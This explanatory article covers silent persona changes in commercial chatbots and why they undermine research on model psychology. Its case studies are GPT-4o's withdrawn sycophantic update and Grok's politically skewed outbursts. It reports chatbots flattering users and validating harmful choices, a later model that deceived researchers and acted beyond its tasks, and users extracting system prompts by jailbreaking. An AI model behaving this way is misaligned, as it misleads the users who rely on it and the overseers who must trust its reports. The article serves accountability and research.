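# Undisclosed persona changes in deployed chatbots and what they mean for research on model psychology

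## How a chatbot's persona is set and how it can change without notice

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok are commercial services that run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Each chatbot has a *persona*, which is the stable manner, attitudes and self-description it shows its users. One chatbot may be warm and wordy and another dry, or one may say it has feelings while another denies having them. A company can change these traits without renaming the product. Companies have announced some *persona changes* in advance, while others came to light because users complained.

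The changes matter to people who rely on a chatbot for advice or company. They also matter to researchers who test chatbots for personality, values or bias, because they usually publish results under a product's name, and readers assume the product stays the same.

### The layers behind a persona

The deepest layer of a chatbot's persona is the model itself. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, then put it through *post-training*, which shapes how the chatbot behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. The model first learns from examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, its answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI combines several of these scores, called *reward signals*,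 which cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

The weight of each training signal matters as much as the choice of signals. For example, suppose a user shows the chatbot a poor business plan. In invented scores, a flattering answer earns 0.9 for user approval and 0.5 for accuracy, and a frank one earns 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 30% of the total and accuracy for 70%, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.81 to 0.62. If approval counts for 80% and accuracy for 20%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.82 to 0.66. Training can therefore produce a more flattering chatbot even if nobody intends it. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with, praising or validating the user beyond what is true or good for them.

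Post-training changes less often than the other layers. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model, which then ran ChatGPT, or about one every ten weeks. All five focused on personality and helpfulness. Outsiders cannot inspect the inner workings of a closed model, so they learn of new training from the company or from the chatbot's answers. OpenAI also tests each candidate model on a small number of users before launch, so two people using the same product on the same day may be talking to different models.

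A company can change the *system prompt*, the instructions that the model reads before the user's message, much faster than it can retrain the model, because it only has to edit text. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one such change. On 16 April 2026 the company told the model in Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep most final responses under about 100 words. In combination with other prompt changes, the instruction made the tool worse at coding. Anthropic removed it on 20 April and published an explanation on 23 April.

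Outsiders can see part of this layer at some companies. Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps, but according to its *System prompts* page, the published text for current models covers only some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions Anthropic does not publish. The programmer Simon Willison keeps a dated archive of the published prompts. Willison (2026) showed in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic revised the prompt for Claude Opus 4 twice and the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 once without giving either model a new version number.

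Some instructions in the archive directly concern persona. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 instructs the model to be brief and to avoid words such as "genuinely" and "honestly". The previous model's prompt let Claude end a conversation after warning an abusive user once, while the new prompt calls for steadiness and self-respect instead. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about ending conversations, it described rules that are not in the published prompt and attributed them to separate blocks of text for memory, search and other tools. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, though Anthropic confirms that unpublished versions exist.

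Memory makes the persona vary from one user to the next. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, uploaded files and a connected Gmail account, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Makes GPT-5.5 Instant the Default ChatGPT Model*. The stored material grows as a person uses the service, so the chatbot's manner can shift for that person without any action by the company. The company can also change how much of the material the model uses. OpenAI strengthened personalization in May 2026, starting with paying Plus and Pro subscribers on the web, as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported. Users can see some of the stored context behind an answer, but a researcher with a fresh account sees none of what has accumulated in other people's accounts. This difference may matter for sycophancy, because OpenAI has seen memory make it worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of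 a broad effect.

A *router* is software that decides which model answers a given message. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes one, introduced in August 2025, that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Its choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". When a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models took over. The persona could change from one message to the next. How the router chose could also change, because OpenAI kept training it on signals such as when users switched models manually. Fortune (2025) reported that many users assumed GPT-5 was a single model.

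The models behind a router can differ in tone. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes giving Plus and Pro users one model for both quick and deeper answers. One stated aim was that asking for more thought would no longer feel like switching to a model with a different tone.

The last layer, text retrieved from outside sources, is partly beyond the company's control. A chatbot that searches the web or a social network adds the pages or posts it finds to the model's input. If they discuss the chatbot, they can affect how it describes itself. This material changes as fast as people post. Users may see links to some of it, but they rarely see the rules the software uses to select it, which a company can change as easily as a system prompt.

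In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort all these changes into three layers. The model layer is the trained model itself, and the system layer is what surrounds it, including system prompts, retrieval and routing. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API, and the substitution of one model for another mid-session. They argue that most current AI rules apply to the model layer, although many of the changes users encounter happen in the other two layers.

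### What a model's name refers to

Models have two kinds of name. A *snapshot* name refers to one fixed version and usually includes a date, as in gpt-5-2025-08-07. An *alias* is a name that the company can point at a new version at any time. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model under the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall found that this alias pointed to ten documented releases over nineteen months. A program that requested deepseek-chat throughout that period would have received answers from a succession of models without any change to its own code.

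A chatbot's persona can also depend on how people access it. Most people use a *chat interface* (the app or website), while most researchers use the *API*, which lets their own programs send thousands of questions and store the answers. Anthropic's updates to the system prompt in its Claude apps, for example, do not apply to the API, so the same model can receive different instructions in the two places. One name can also cover two versions of a model within a company's own products. In August 2026, OpenAI tuned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation and made it available only in the Chat part of ChatGPT. The GPT-5.6 Sol behind two other products, Work and Codex, did not change.

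A dated snapshot gives researchers something stable to test, but it may not be what the public is using. Abraham and Bucknall, who score companies on their disclosure practices, found that none of the seven that have both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. OpenAI offers an API alias, chat-latest, for the model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* says that snapshots are meant to keep performance and behaviour consistent, but the only version it lists is chat-latest itself.

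In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated snapshot of the ChatGPT version of GPT-5 for academic work. The user said the system prompt could stay hidden, as long as the behaviour behind published results did not change. A snapshot would solve much of the problem for API studies, but it would not capture memory, routing or the other things that an app adds.

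### Silent updates and degrees of disclosure

A *silent update* is a change that affects a chatbot's behaviour, made without a public notice that ties it to a named version and a date. This definition, which follows Abraham and Bucknall, includes an undisclosed change to a router even if every model behind the router stays the same, but not a large persona change that the company documents properly.

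Companies disclose persona changes in varying detail. An entry of 22 January 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* is a relatively open example. OpenAI named the version (GPT-5.2 Instant), said it was changing the system prompt, and described the intended effect as a more conversational default personality that adapts its tone to the context. A researcher could mark that date in a dataset and know roughly what to look for, though OpenAI did not include the wording of the new prompt.

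Other notices contain little more than a date. On 12 August 2024 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o that users tended to prefer. It said it would like to explain exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still an open research problem. That is a fair point, but users still had to work out the differences for themselves. The 5 November 2024 notice for GPT-4o mini was a single sentence about which users had received the update.

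Researchers who follow only OpenAI's *Changelog* for API developers can also learn when a model changed without learning that its manner did. The entry for 10 February 2026 records only that the alias gpt-5.2-chat-latest now pointed to the latest model in ChatGPT, while OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes for that day described responses "more measured and grounded in tone". On 16 March, the ChatGPT notes mentioned a reduction in teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe…", but the API entry did not. The later alias chat-latest received new versions on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, and none of the four *Changelog* entries describes a change in behaviour.

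Sometimes a company explains a change only after it has affected users. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini deployed less than a week earlier. The company had meant to improve the length of responses, but its automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. On 4 February 2026 OpenAI restored a setting for long reasoning in GPT-5.2 Thinking and disclosed that it had accidentally lowered the setting in January. Such explanations let researchers re-examine their data if they recorded when they collected it.

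Changes that a company never announces are at the closed end of this scale. Outsiders can detect them only from the chatbot's answers, which vary from one attempt to the next even when nothing has changed. Even the company may struggle to tell whether something has changed. When users complained about Claude Code in March 2026, Anthropic at first found the reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. The episodes in the sections below fall at different points on the scale, and some moved along it as companies explained more.

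### What model psychology assumes

*Model psychology* is research that tests chatbots for traits, values, biases or emotions, or studies their self-reports. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reviews the field, which borrows many of its methods from human psychology. Researchers give models personality questionnaires such as the Big Five Inventory, in which respondents rate their agreement with statements about sociability, worry and other traits. They also pose moral dilemmas. Takemoto (2024), for example, found that GPT models appeared to favour saving more lives and to put humans before animals. Researchers compare a model's self-reports, such as its stated confidence in its abilities, with what it does on hard questions. They also run simulated conversations and scenarios. Zakazov and colleagues (2024) put models through a version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority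 orders the participant to give another person electric shocks.

The results are fragile even when the model stays fixed. Oh and Demberg (2025) reversed many of the moral preferences in such dilemmas by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Models have also agreed both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. Lin concludes that researchers should show that a test gives consistent results before they argue about what it measures.

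One standard check is *test-retest reliability*, which measures whether a test gives similar scores when the same subject takes it again. It matters partly because it limits how strongly the test's scores can correlate with an outcome. Even if the outcome is measured perfectly, the correlation can be at most the square root of the test's reliability, so a reliability of 0.40 limits it to about 0.63, however strong the true relationship is. The Big Five Inventory-2, a well-established questionnaire for humans, has reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks.

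With people, the check can take for granted that the same person returns after eight weeks. For a chatbot, Lin specifies that the repeat must use the same version and settings. If the version has changed, a difference between the two scores may come from the questionnaire, the randomness in the model's answers or the update, and researchers cannot tell which from the scores alone. Similarly, in an experiment that tests a chatbot before and after some treatment, researchers can mistake the effect of a hidden update between the two rounds for an effect of the treatment. Lin calls this problem version-drift confounding.

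Collecting all the data within a few days avoids comparing different versions, but it doesn't tell researchers which version they tested. If an unusual persona was live during those days, the results may be consistent across repetitions, but the published scores will describe a chatbot that users can no longer reach.

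## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The company withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. In November, a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), added an inside account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

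### Six days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage and feedback, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed its system prompt to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April the company began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) quotes a 29 April post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day.

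*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) published the system prompts from before and after Sunday's change, which a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from the chatbot. In the earlier prompt, OpenAI told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone, and in the new one it told the model to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, at first blamed the system prompt used at launch. OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line had not caused the problem, and other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer.

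The sycophancy came from the trained model, and the new system prompt only partly suppressed it. OpenAI later wrote in its GPT-5 system card that system prompts affect answers less than post-training does, and that it had also adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in service. The restored chatbot therefore differed slightly from the one people had used before 24 April, even if the model was the same.

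Within six days, users could get four different combinations of model and system prompt under the name GPT-4o, and on some days two people could get different combinations at the same time.

| Dates in 2025 | Model version | System prompt | Who met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 24 April | Late March | Earlier prompt | Everyone except people in tests of new versions |
| 24–25 April | Late March or April | Earlier prompt | Depended on whether the rollout had reached the user |
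| 25 April to late on 27 April | April | Earlier prompt | All users |
| Late on 27 April to 28 April | April | Patched prompt | All users |
| 28–29 April | April or restored | Patched prompt on the April version | Free users returned to the earlier version before paying users |
| After the rollback | Restored | Adjusted prompt | All users |

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* have no dated entry for either prompt change. Later accounts are also imprecise about the dates. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit that tested GPT-4o after these events, states in its timeline that OpenAI reversed the update after a week, but the reversal began four days after the rollout started.

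### What users reported

Complaints appeared almost at once. One Reddit user described pitching ChatGPT a joke business selling "shit on a stick". According to the post's title, the chatbot called the idea genius and recommended putting $30,000 into it. Willison (2025) reproduced the reply, which praised the plan as "performance art disguised as a gag gift" and said the user had thought through production, safety and marketing with "incredible instinct".

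Other examples involved people's health. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot, reported by BBC News, in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user it was "proud" of them for deciding to come off their medication. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes GPT-4o praising the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions.

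Some of these users were deliberately trying to provoke a bad answer, and people share the most striking results. Screenshots also leave out any stored memories or custom instructions that may have shaped the reply. So we can't use the posts to estimate how often ordinary conversations went this way. OpenAI's own admission is stronger evidence that the problem was real. The company acknowledged that the model had flattered people, and had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

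Users found it hard to tell whether the chatbot had changed or they were imagining it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one person welcomed the company's explanation after "wondering if it was just me". Another had noticed constant cheerleading and had been unable to stop it by prompting. A third wanted a change log before each update and the option to postpone it. Someone replied that ChatGPT users cannot choose which revision of GPT-4o they get.

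Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that some users had enjoyed the update's outgoing, emoji-rich personality, particularly for brainstorming and design. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that people had noticed the sycophancy only because GPT-4o was so bad at it. If he is right, a model that flattered more skilfully could stay in service much longer before anyone complained.

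### How the training went wrong

The April version combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, improve memory and give the model fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the model's sycophancy once they were combined.

OpenAI gave the most detail about the reward signals. It had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people can rate an answer before they know whether its advice was any good, and they sometimes prefer agreement to correction. OpenAI already had a primary reward signal that limited sycophancy, and it believes the changes together weakened that signal's influence.

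Training changes that are harmless one at a time can be harmful together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while newer signals score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If one change gives the newer signals 15% of the total weight, the frank answer still scores higher by 0.85 × 0.2 − 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.125, so three changes of this size would each pass a separate test. Together they would raise the newer signals' share to 45%, and the flattering answer would score higher by 0.45 × 0.3 − 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.025. The two answers score equally when the share is 40%. Real training is messier than this, and fresher data is not a reward signal, but small shifts in the same direction can still add up.

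OpenAI's explanations differ in emphasis. It blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in its first post and described a combination of causes in its second. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company identified one cause, which was giving too much weight to the exchanges users liked. It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. OpenAI described ratings as a regular part of training in its first post but called the ratings signal an addition in its second. Perhaps it had previously used the ratings in another way.

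OpenAI could separate the causes by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and comparing how sycophantic the resulting models were. Neither post includes such a comparison. There is good evidence that the ratings were a cause, because OpenAI's public and internal accounts agree on it, but nobody outside the company can say how much the other changes contributed.

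### Why the tests did not stop the launch

Engineers had created many candidate versions for the April update. They narrowed these to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate at which people came back had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

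None of OpenAI's standard checks was well suited to finding flattery. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions without live users, covered math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, but a sycophantic chatbot can also harm well-meaning users, for example by encouraging a poor decision about money or medicine.

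None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Company researchers were studying emotional reliance and how chatbots mirror users, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. A test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

More fundamentally, the A/B tests could not distinguish answers that were more useful from answers that were merely more flattering. They measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The new reward signal had pushed the model towards answers that earned thumbs-up ratings, so good results were to be expected in either case. OpenAI later acknowledged that the tests lacked the right signals to measure the model's sycophancy.

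Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off during hands-on testing, which the company calls a "vibe check". OpenAI wrote in its May account that this testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

The New York Times account suggests the warning was clearer. A member of the Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

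Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal test finding. OpenAI wrote that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it described the warning more vaguely than the employees remembered it. Neither account is neutral, because the reporters granted anonymity to some sources and the company had a reputation to protect.

OpenAI had favourable numbers, but the testers were uneasy. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reports that McLaughlin said at the time that OpenAI had never shipped an update to the main GPT-4o line faster. OpenAI did not list haste among the causes.

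### How much OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI announced the update publicly. On 25 April Altman wrote on X that the company had updated GPT-4o and "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI's release notes for the same day list changes to when the model saves memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". OpenAI intended these changes to make the chatbot more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes.

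By 26 April, Altman had already acknowledged part of the problem, conceding that the model "glazes too much" (slang for excessive flattery) and promising a fix, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported.

Anyone following these channels could therefore learn that the personality had changed and roughly when, but not that it had become more agreeable. Some users had received the model on 24 April, a day before Altman's post. Despite the publicity, the update was silent under the definition used here, because OpenAI gave the new version no name of its own and no notice tied the update to a named version.

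In its May account, OpenAI admitted that it "didn't proactively announce" the update, because it had expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. The first admission seems inconsistent with Altman's post, but the company may have meant that it made no formal announcement beyond that post and an entry in the notes.

OpenAI described the changes it intended to make, but its tests had not revealed the sycophancy, so even a complete list of intended changes would not have warned users about it. A version name and the exact times of the update would still have let researchers identify the affected data afterwards.

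### Whether the update reached the API

The API alias chatgpt-4o-latest was the closest equivalent to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but public evidence does not establish whether the alias received the April version.

When OpenAI introduced the alias in August 2024, it said the alias would point to the latest GPT-4o model used in ChatGPT. The Decoder wrote on 26 April 2025 that this was still the case. But Neowin had reported a day earlier that the update was available only in ChatGPT, not yet through the API.

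When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in March, its release notes said the new model was available as chatgpt-4o-latest, and its developer account on X confirmed this, according to Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*. By contrast, the April entry does not mention the API, and both posts about the rollback discuss only GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

The two news reports would be compatible if the alias usually followed ChatGPT after a delay. OpenAI might then have withdrawn the April version before the alias reached it. Or the alias may have switched to that version after Neowin published its report. The Decoder may also have repeated the alias's general purpose without checking which model it pointed to. Researchers who used chatgpt-4o-latest between 24 and 29 April should treat the version they tested as unknown.

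Dated snapshots were almost certainly unaffected, because they are fixed by design and OpenAI has given no indication that it altered one. The plain API name gpt-4o was also separate from the ChatGPT version. It pointed to the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, according to a 2025 post in the forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*. A researcher who requested gpt-4o in late April would therefore have tested a model from the previous August, while people using "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT were talking to a quite different one.

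OpenAI said in March that it planned to bring that month's improvements to a dated API model within weeks. It never released one, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 remains the latest fixed snapshot of GPT-4o. Researchers therefore have no public snapshot of the April version or the late-March version before it.

### How sycophantic the restored version was

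OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced" responses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, the update of late March. Altman had criticised GG too when he wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying. The reporters say OpenAI did not want to restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

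*The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a different account, in which OpenAI reverted to gpt-4o-2024-11-20. The New York Times version is more plausible because OpenAI wrote that it had returned to the "previous" version of GPT-4o, and its release notes list the March update immediately before the April one.

The sycophancy may have started earlier. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI released GG only on 27 March, so some of these conversations may have involved an earlier version. It is therefore risky for researchers to treat all data from before 24 April as a clean baseline.

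Complaints continued after the rollback. Two weeks after the update, Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* found little evidence that OpenAI had fixed the problem. New York Times reporters described ChatGPT as an echo chamber for some people throughout that spring and summer, and found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. The April version was live for only a few days, so it cannot explain a pattern that lasted for months, and individual cases cannot establish how much any version contributed.

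OpenAI published sycophancy scores in the GPT-5 system card in August 2025. On a test where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the fast GPT-5 model scored 0.052. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5, so these scores alone might exaggerate the improvement. But in early tests with real users, sycophancy was also 69% less common with the new model among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The card has no scores for the version OpenAI withdrew in April, so the size of the original change and how much of it the rollback reversed remain unknown.

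### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception, reliability and hallucination (the invention of facts) as possible reasons to block a launch, based on testers' judgements even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

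OpenAI said it would announce updates to the models in ChatGPT, even if they seemed subtle, and explain known limitations. This commitment did not cover the API. Ten days later, OpenAI published a short note about an edit to GPT-4o's system instructions that was meant to make image generation more reliable.

GPT-4o itself stayed in ChatGPT for most of another year. OpenAI removed it when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after protests. Some users wanted more time to move their creative work to another model, and some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. Users continued to campaign for the model, and Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026.

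On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to a company statement quoted in Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). That share probably understates the demand, since OpenAI had brought the model back for paying users and most people use ChatGPT for free. Until 3 April, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API on 17 February, which ended researchers' last regular means of testing the later ChatGPT versions of the model.

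In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), which drew on a Wall Street Journal story.

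The decision is consistent with the promise of May 2025, but it was an easier case than the one OpenAI had faced that April, because deception and unauthorised actions are recognised safety failures, while excessive warmth is harder to define and users may reward it. We can't tell from the cancellation whether OpenAI would now withhold a model that performed well in A/B tests but felt slightly off to a few experienced testers.

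## Grok's outbursts of February, May and July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which Musk promotes as "maximally truth-seeking" and less liberal than its rivals. People can talk to it privately or mention the @grok account in a thread on X, his social network, to get a public reply. The public bot has its own system prompt and draws on posts from X when it answers. Anyone can read its mistakes, and three times in 2025 users noticed a sudden change in its behaviour before xAI had explained it.

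OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery to training, whereas xAI blamed each of Grok's failures on instructions given to the model. In July, xAI added that the fault was independent of the model itself. If xAI is right, researchers might dismiss the outbursts as accidental results of how the instructions were worded, which reveal nothing about Grok's own dispositions.

### February: an instruction to ignore critical sources

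xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, and within days users were posting answers that embarrassed the company. Grok said that both Donald Trump and Musk deserved the death penalty, and it called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, described the death-penalty answers as a "really terrible and bad failure". xAI patched them through the system prompt, where Futurism's *Get Grokked* found a new instruction to reply that an AI may not make that choice.

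By 23 February users had found another instruction, which told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits screenshots of it to an X user known as Wyatt Walls, who still got Grok to criticise both men despite the instruction.

Babuschkin confirmed the line was real. He wrote that an employee had added it without asking anyone, that xAI removed it once users pointed it out, and that Musk "was not involved at any point" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said the employee came from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. According to eWeek, he admitted that xAI's code reviewers had missed the change.

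The line cannot have been in Grok 3's prompt for more than about six days, though it is unclear when the employee added it. Its wording is well established because users extracted it and the company confirmed it, but Babuschkin is the only source for who added it and why. He presented the episode as a success for open prompts, but users could read this one only by getting Grok to repeat it. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) pointed out that the prompt also contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin replied that the instruction was meant to keep prompt text out of ordinary answers.

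Removing the line restored the earlier behaviour only temporarily. When The Decoder repeated the misinformation question on 13 April, Grok 2 and Grok 3 both answered that the biggest source was hard to identify, even after the tester rephrased the question. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. Further training, a filter or a different selection of search results could each explain the new answers. Since both models had changed in the same way, a layer they shared may be the likelier cause, but outsiders could not check. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such controls.

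### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in unrelated conversations. One person had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, another had asked about a baseball player's salary, and a third had posted a picture of a dog. When users objected, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

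Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the replies stopped within hours and that many were deleted. The broadcaster CNBC reproduced the behaviour while it was live, so the evidence does not rest on screenshots alone.

xAI responded late on 15 May. It wrote that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the public bot's prompt, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever did it had evaded the company's review process. xAI did not name the person.

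The day before the edit, Musk had shared a video of white crosses in South Africa, with a caption claiming that each stood for a murdered white farmer. Grok told users that the crosses commemorate farmers of any race. In *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, Gizmodo suspected that Musk, or an employee who wanted to please him, made the edit, but acknowledged having no proof.

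The wording of the edit is also unknown. xAI never released it, so Kröger and Barkett (2025) could not include it in their experiments for *Don't Change My View*, a study of methods for detecting political steering. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the prompts xAI published afterwards contained mostly technical instructions and no sign of political influence. This would be expected if xAI had already restored the earlier version.

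Grok gave conflicting answers about the edit. It told several users that it had instructions to treat white genocide as real, and it gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of those instructions. When CNBC asked whether anyone had programmed it to promote the idea, it answered no. A model may quote its system prompt accurately or invent a plausible instruction, especially when the user's question already suggests one. xAI's statement is broadly consistent with what Grok told Tufekci, but no public evidence confirms the wording.

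The edit may also have affected other subjects. On 15 May, after the off-topic replies had stopped, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised change, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. The text that Grok gave Tufekci included a general instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. If the text is genuine, that instruction would explain why the edit affected more than one subject. By 21 May, The Decoder found Grok relying on mainstream academic sources for both subjects. Researchers who excluded only the few hours of off-topic replies could therefore have kept affected data.

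xAI promised stricter reviews, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and the publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and keep a dated history of every revision. The repository, grok-prompts, holds prompts for "our Grok chat assistant and the @grok bot on X", as xAI describes it. This gave outsiders more than OpenAI had offered during the GPT-4o episode. But staff updated the repository by hand, as Willison (2025) noted, so it could lag behind the prompt in use or leave parts of it out.

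### July: the "MechaHitler" posts

In June Musk objected when Grok answered that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. He wrote that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 4 July he wrote, "We have improved @Grok significantly," and told users they should notice a difference. Like Sam Altman's April post about GPT-4o, the announcement did not name a version or describe the new behaviour.

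Part of the change was visible in the published prompt. xAI now told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dates these lines to Sunday 6 July. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI to the public, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that they were added on Monday (*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, 2025).

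Users soon noticed that Grok's answers had begun to lean right. When asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing, Grok answered that it would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. In another exchange, it agreed that a particular group put subversive themes into films and identified the group as Jewish executives. *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces both exchanges and places them before the worst of the posts.

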